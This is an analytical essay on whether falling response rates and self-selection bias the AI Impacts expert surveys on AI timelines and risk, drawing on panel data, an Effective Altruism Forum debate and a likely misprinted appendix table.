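Grace and colleagues compared the opinions of the NeurIPS and ICML respondents with those of the full sample to see whether adding four venues had made the 2023 answers incomparable with those of 2022. Where they checked, the two groups' answers were very similar. This is evidence that the jump in forecasts between the waves, such as the 13-year shift in the expected date of HLMI, did not come from asking different kinds of researcher.

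However, the check concerns what people think, not how willing they are to respond. Suppose that 20% of NeurIPS and ICML authors replied and 10% of the others, and that respondents in both groups held the same views. The check would have come out as it did, even though the added venues had lowered the response rate by several percentage points. It would also have come out the same if both groups had replied at 15%. The check also doesn't cover people who didn't respond, whose opinions could differ from those of respondents at every venue.

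### Panels that keep the same people

When a survey draws a new list of researchers each time, the average answer can change because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers replied. Recontacting the same researchers rules out changes caused by shifts in who publishes at NeurIPS.

GovAI built the first panel from ESPAI by recontacting the 2016 respondents, 24% of whom answered. AI Impacts' own 2022 panel was larger, with 790 to 880 people to recontact, depending on how much the two GovAI groups overlap. At a 24% response rate, it would have had about 200 members, more than twice as many as GovAI's. A member of the GovAI team pointed out on the forum that the 2016 respondents had received exactly the same questions in 2019, and Stein-Perlman agreed that their answers were comparable. So some members of the 2022 panel could have answered the same questions three times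 over six years.

AI Impacts does not appear to have published the panel's results. Its page on the 2022 wave describes the panel's design but gives no findings, and the paper on the 2023 wave does not discuss the panel. The results would show whether individual researchers changed their forecasts between 2016 and 2022, when the aggregate date for HLMI shifted by only a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began a monthly panel survey in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its first three waves in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They looked for prominent people whom policymakers might consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Of the 4,013 people on their full list, 280 completed at least one survey.

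| Group | People on the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts, probably because the larger figure includes people whom other invitees recommended. The 7.0% is not quite a response rate, since the institute may not have invited everyone on the full list. It is about half the 2023 ESPAI wave's rate even though the panel pays $2,000 a year, but joining the panel also meant agreeing to a long survey every month.

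Industry researchers again responded least often, at half the average rate. People employed at the leading AI labs were 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. The other differences also resemble those in ESPAI. Respondents were younger on average than the people invited (37 compared with 40), and a smaller share had more than ten years' experience (50% compared with 56%).

Murphy and colleagues also recorded whether people had ties to effective altruism, which AI Impacts did not. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible, and many of its members work on risks from AI. People with such ties, defined deliberately broadly to include anyone whose work focused on AI safety, were 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. When the team weighted these respondents to about their share of the invited group, the aggregate results hardly changed. Citation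 counts and employers would not have revealed this imbalance, so the small differences that ESPAI found on measured traits are only limited reassurance about unmeasured ones.

Most people who joined stayed. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) completed both the first wave and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026. At most 399 experts and superforecasters took part in the first wave, so at least 66% were still answering about nine months later. GovAI kept 24% of its panel over three years, but it had not promised them regular income or told them in 2016 that anyone would write to them again.

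In the eighth wave, the institute asked panel members to rate the impact AI will have had by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. New invitees cannot have caused that rise. It was also small compared with many individual changes: across all matched participants, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Two separate samples would have shown the change in the average but not how many people changed their minds in each direction.

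AI Impacts could invite the 2,778 people who answered in 2023 to take the survey again. If 24% of them replied, about 670 researchers would have answered the same questions twice, compared with the 49 whose answers GovAI could match in 2019.

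## Whether reported risk moved as response rates fell

Critics of ESPAI suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to answer it. If unworried researchers also stopped answering faster than worried ones, reported risk should have risen as the response rate fell. AI Impacts kept most questions almost unchanged, so the first three waves are comparable.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
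| Response rate | 21.5% | 17.3% | 15.0% |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | not reported | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment, median (mean) | not asked | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| The same, from human inability to control AI, median (mean) | not asked | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
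| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 69% | 70% |

Russell's problem is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with a badly specified goal will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". There is no column for 2024 because AI Impacts has not published a response rate for that wave. Grace and colleagues don't give the share of 2016 respondents who put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. It may have been close to the 38% in 2023, since the mean and median probabilities for that outcome were the same in both years.

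The response rate fell over both intervals, but few answers changed steadily as it did. The mean risk rose by five points and then fell by five. The HLMI forecast moved by one year while the response rate fell 4.3 points, and by 13 years while it fell 2.3 points. Support for safety research rose by 20 points over the first interval and hardly at all over the second.

The median of 5% is a poor guide to whether opinion moved, because most people answer in round numbers. The median stays at 5% as long as more than half of respondents give at least 5% and fewer than half give at least 10%. In 2022, 48% gave at least 10%, so the median was close to rising to 10%. In 2023, 38% did, and the median was still 5%.

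In 2023, respondents gave a mean probability of 9% to an extremely bad outcome but 16.2% to extinction or severe disempowerment, even though the first category seems to include the second. That seven-point gap between two question wordings is larger than any change in mean risk between waves.

GovAI's 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences, which had a response rate of 17% to 20%, is a partial check. Its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than in either the 2016 or the 2022 AI Impacts survey. If falling response rates had inflated reported risk, the figure would have been 5% or more. This is weak evidence, though, because GovAI had reworded the definition of HLMI.

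### The bias formula applied to the three waves

The fall in the response rate adds little nonresponse bias if the gap between respondents' and nonrespondents' average answers stays the same. With a constant gap of four points on the extremely bad outcome question, the fall between 2016 and 2023 would have added about a quarter of a point of bias.

A changing gap between respondents and nonrespondents could move the reported mean much more. Suppose the true average among all invited researchers was 7% throughout. Nonrespondents must then have averaged 6.5% in 2016, 5.5% in 2022 and 6.6% in 2023 to produce the reported means of 9%, 14% and 9%. Their average would have needed to move only slightly because they outnumber respondents by about five to one, so this explanation is arithmetically possible. The timing is harder to explain, because the response rate fell both times, yet the gap would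 have had to widen by about six points between 2016 and 2022 and then narrow by about as much in 2023.

Only the first interval, from 2016 to 2022, fits the critics' suspicion. The mean risk rose, the median for an extremely good outcome halved, and many more respondents took safety research and Russell's problem seriously. A loss of unworried researchers would have had all these effects. In 2016, of every 100 people contacted, about 10.6 answered and wanted more priority for safety research, while 11.0 answered and did not. In 2022 the figures were 11.9 and 5.4. Both pairs of figures assume that the random subset of respondents who saw the question was typical. If nobody had changed their mind, people who didn't want more priority for safety research would have become half as likely to answer, and everyone else slightly more likely.

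A halving would be a large effect, since researchers in industry, the most reluctant group AI Impacts measured in 2023, still responded at 61% of the average rate. It seems more likely that many researchers changed their minds over six years of rapid AI progress, though some selection could have added to the shift. The unpublished results of AI Impacts' 2022 recontact panel could distinguish changed minds from selection.

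### Holding opinions fixed from 2022 to 2023

Suppose instead that no researcher's opinion changed between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and that the fall from 48% to 38% came entirely from a change in who answered. The table shows the number of respondents per 100 people invited, split into those who put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome (the more worried group) and the rest. The 2023 figures count only invitations to working addresses.

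| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents: more worried | 8.3 | 5.7 | −31% |
| All respondents: less worried | 9.0 | 9.3 | +4% |
| Only those who answered this question: more worried | 6.3 | 5.6 | −11% |
| Only those who answered this question: less worried | 6.8 | 9.1 | +33% |

The top two rows are based on the assumption that respondents who never answered the question were split the same way as those who did. If they were, the whole fall in the response rate came from the more worried researchers. The usual criticism is the opposite, that unworried researchers stay away.

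The bottom two rows drop that assumption and count only the 559 people who answered the question in 2022 and the 2,704 who did in 2023. The share of invited people who answered then rises from 13.1% to 14.6%. As a share of those invited, the more worried group still shrinks, but the main change is that the less worried group grows by a third. If we divide by all the emails sent in 2023, the more worried group shrinks by 19% and the less worried group grows by 23%.

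The drop from 48% to 38% is more than four standard errors, too large to be chance. The four venues added in 2023 might explain it. About 58% of participants that year had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If 48% of them still belonged to the more worried group, the figure for everyone else would have to be about 24% to bring the total down to 38%. Grace and colleagues found that the two sets of authors had similar opinions, but their published comparison covers only forecast dates, where the difference for HLMI was a quarter of a year. The same comparison for the risk question would show whether the new venues explain the drop.

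### Why only 559 people answered in 2022

In 2022, 738 people answered at least one question, and 559 of them answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues note that all participants received that question, so the lower number comes from people leaving the survey rather than from random assignment. Of the 738, 711 answered at least one question about when machines will reach a milestone, and 536 finished. Those who left appear to have done so mostly during these earlier timing questions.

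Grace and colleagues also report that more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. If that holds for 2022, at most about 620 people saw the outcome question, and at least 117 had left the survey before reaching it. They can't have left because the question annoyed them, but they may have been less interested in the future of AI, and so perhaps less worried about it.

If all 179 people who left the 2022 questionnaire unfinished would have given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% that year would have been 36%, slightly below the 2023 figure, instead of 48%. Unfinished questionnaires could therefore explain the apparent drop in concern, but only if nearly everyone who left would have given less than 10%. If those who left were half as likely as those who stayed to give at least 10%, the 2022 share would have been 42%, and about four points of the fall would remain.

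The mean for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly between the two waves, so answers became less extreme in both directions. That would make sense if people with mild views were more likely to quit the survey in 2022 than in 2023, when AI Impacts had changed the order and flow of the questions.

Question order may also have affected the answers directly. In 2016 the outcome question came after questions about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own progress. In 2023 it was on an early page, and half of the respondents had just rated everyday harms such as misinformation. If the 2022 wave kept the 2016 order, its respondents reached the outcome question in a different frame of mind from the 2023 respondents.

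The extinction questions support this kind of explanation, because their means barely changed between 2022 and 2023. If worried researchers had become much less willing to respond, the means should have fallen on both the extinction and outcome questions. Only 149 people answered the main version of the extinction question in 2022, so its mean has a standard error of almost two points, but a fall of five points, like the one on the outcome question, would still have been easy to see.

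### The criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum

AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum. There, lilly, the critic who had questioned the survey's response rate and cost, also argued that its figures on risk were probably biased. The critic wrote that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. The critic also thought the loaded subject made bias especially likely, and wasn't inclined to revise any beliefs about what AI researchers think based on a 15% response rate.

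Another commenter asked how large the bias could be. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, a reported share of 40% would mean a true share of about 20%. In general, if a survey finds a share *s* and worried people are *k* times as likely to answer as others, the true share is

*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

| Relative likelihood of worried researchers answering | True share if 48% reported (2022) | True share if 38% reported (2023) |
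|---|---|---|
| The same | 48% | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 38% | 29% |
| 2 times | 32% | 23% |
| 3 times | 24% | 17% |

The commenter considered a factor of two or three implausible because the invitation described the survey as about progress in AI, which is only indirectly linked to opinions about risk. The largest measured differences, such as the one between academia and industry, were around a factor of 1.5, so a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%. This seems a reasonable guess, although people decide whether to answer partly out of interest in the subject, which public profiles don't record.

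The commenter also argued that bias matters less for tracking changes in opinion, but this is true only if the selection factor stays the same. With a factor of 1.5 in 2022 and no selection in 2023, the true share would be 38% in both years, and the reported drop in concern would come entirely from the change in selection.

The critic replied that a response rate below about 70% generally raises concerns about nonresponse bias, and that respondents were probably younger, lower paid and more familiar with earlier AI Impacts surveys. Grace asked where the critic got the impression that researchers were unconcerned, and why it should be less biased than a survey. The critic cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom thought the results didn't match colleagues' views. The other commenter's impressions of academic opinion broadly matched the results. Both commenters'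 impressions are weak evidence, since people tend to talk to colleagues who think as they do.

The direction of the bias is also unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers might expect HLMI sooner and worry less about its consequences.

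*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a clearly self-selected audience at a Harvard University event, using nearly the same extinction question as ESPAI. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% in ESPAI. Selection accounts for only part of the gap, because the Harvard survey also came more than two years later and worded the question slightly differently. Still, the ESPAI respondents look very different from an audience drawn by concern about AI.

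### Grace's replies on self-selection

Grace told the critic that the invitation had not been specific about the topic, and she gave a longer defence in AI Impacts' FAQ. A vague invitation is less of a safeguard when people recognise the survey. The invitation linked to past results and named some of the researchers and their affiliations. The 2022 results had also appeared in the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and *Vox* before the 2023 wave began.

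If recognition from that publicity had drawn in worried researchers, the 2023 respondents should have been more worried than those of 2022, but they were equally or less worried, depending on the question. Grace makes a similar point about 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown and the median was already 5%. The mean was also the same in 2016 as in 2023, which is better evidence than the median.

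Grace's second argument is that few people dropped out. She reasons that if researchers had refused the survey because they disliked questions about extinction, others would have quit when they reached those questions, but 95% of the 2023 respondents finished. However, anyone who quit partway gave up $50, while anyone who ignored the email lost nothing they had started to earn. People who disliked the subject could therefore have been less likely to start the survey but still have finished it once they did. The argument also doesn't apply to 2022, when 27% didn't finish.

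If all 492 people who opened the 2023 questionnaire and answered nothing had left because they thought the risk was below 10%, including them would lower the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 32%. The real effect must be smaller, since many would have left before the page that mentioned extinction.

Grace also considers people who decline the survey because of their opinions, and doubts that they make up as much as 10% of nonrespondents. If they did, and none of them were worried, the 38% would fall to about 35%, assuming the other nonrespondents resembled respondents. A much larger group of refusers would lower the share much further, and the twelve explanations AI Impacts received in 2024 are too few to rule out such a group.

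Her strongest argument concerns respondents who had hardly considered the subject, since they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction. AI Impacts asked everyone how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, and removing them would lower the 38% only to about 31%, even if all of them were in the more worried group.

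This is convincing evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't create the 5% median. It is less informative about sceptics who didn't respond, because a researcher who had thought little about the subject and found it silly could have ignored the email. There is also little reason to treat answers from people who have thought little about a question as considered forecasts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

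### The appendix table on amount of thought

People who had thought more gave higher risks. On the extinction questions, their median was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. An appendix table in Grace and colleagues' preprint, which the journal version repeats, suggests a far larger difference on the outcome question:

| Share giving more than 10% to | Little thought (621 people) | A lot of thought (1,113 people) |
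|---|---|---|
| An extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
| An extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |

These figures can't be right. The next table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome among the people who had thought more about the subject, which is impossible if 71% of them gave more than 10%. The figures also imply that the two groups together included about 1,000 people who gave more than 10%, out of roughly 1,030 among all respondents. That would leave almost nobody among the 900 or more people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. If the figures were right, the criticism would be much stronger, because a survey that attracted people interested in the subject would greatly overstate concern.

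The two figures in the right-hand column are most likely swapped. If 71% is the figure for an extremely good outcome and 41% for an extremely bad one, and the threshold is "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%", the numbers fit both the medians and the overall 38%. The group that had given the subject a moderate amount of thought would then be at about 37%, between the 34% and 41% of the other two. This is an inference, but it can be checked against the anonymised answers that AI Impacts has posted.

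The correction changes the estimated size of any bias. Suppose people who had thought a lot about the subject were twice as likely to answer as everyone else. Giving each of them half weight lowers the overall share from 38% to about 37% with the corrected figures, but to 29% with the printed ones. The printed figures would support the critics, but the corrected ones suggest that even strong selection on interest hardly changes the result.

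### Three waves and the events between them

Three waves are too few to establish a correlation between response rates and opinions. With only three points, a correlation coefficient has to be above 0.997 or below −0.997 to be statistically significant. The response rate has a correlation of −0.17 with the mean risk, 0.81 with the HLMI year and −0.95 with support for safety research. Even a correlation as strong as −0.95 would arise by chance about one time in five. An unrelated quantity that varied at random would have a one in three chance of rising both times or falling both times between waves, and would then seem to follow the falling response rate.

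More survey waves would only partly help separate the effect of falling response rates from the effects of other changes over the same years. The response rate has fallen steadily, and so has the time left before any given AI milestone. Before the 2022 wave, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model whose release the review of forecasting methods gives as an example of an event that could change experts' views. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. The Future of Life Institute also published an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, and the Center for AI Safety published a statement on AI risk that many researchers signed.

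These events can explain why the HLMI forecast moved 13 years closer, even if nonresponse had no effect. They explain the answers about risk less well, since two widely publicised warnings might be expected to raise concern, yet the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell. Researchers may have found the new systems reassuring, or the events may have raised concern among some and lowered it among others. Grace and colleagues also list an American executive order and a British summit on AI safety among that year's developments, but both came after the questionnaire closed on 24 October 2023.

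Comparing respondents within a single wave would avoid the problem of events between waves. AI Impacts knows when each person answered, so it could compare those who replied to the first email with those who needed several reminders. Late respondents would probably not have answered a survey with fewer reminders, so they are the closest available stand-in for people who never replied. If they reported lower risk than early respondents, that would directly support the critics' suspicion. The 2023 wave alone has more than 2,700 responses for this test.
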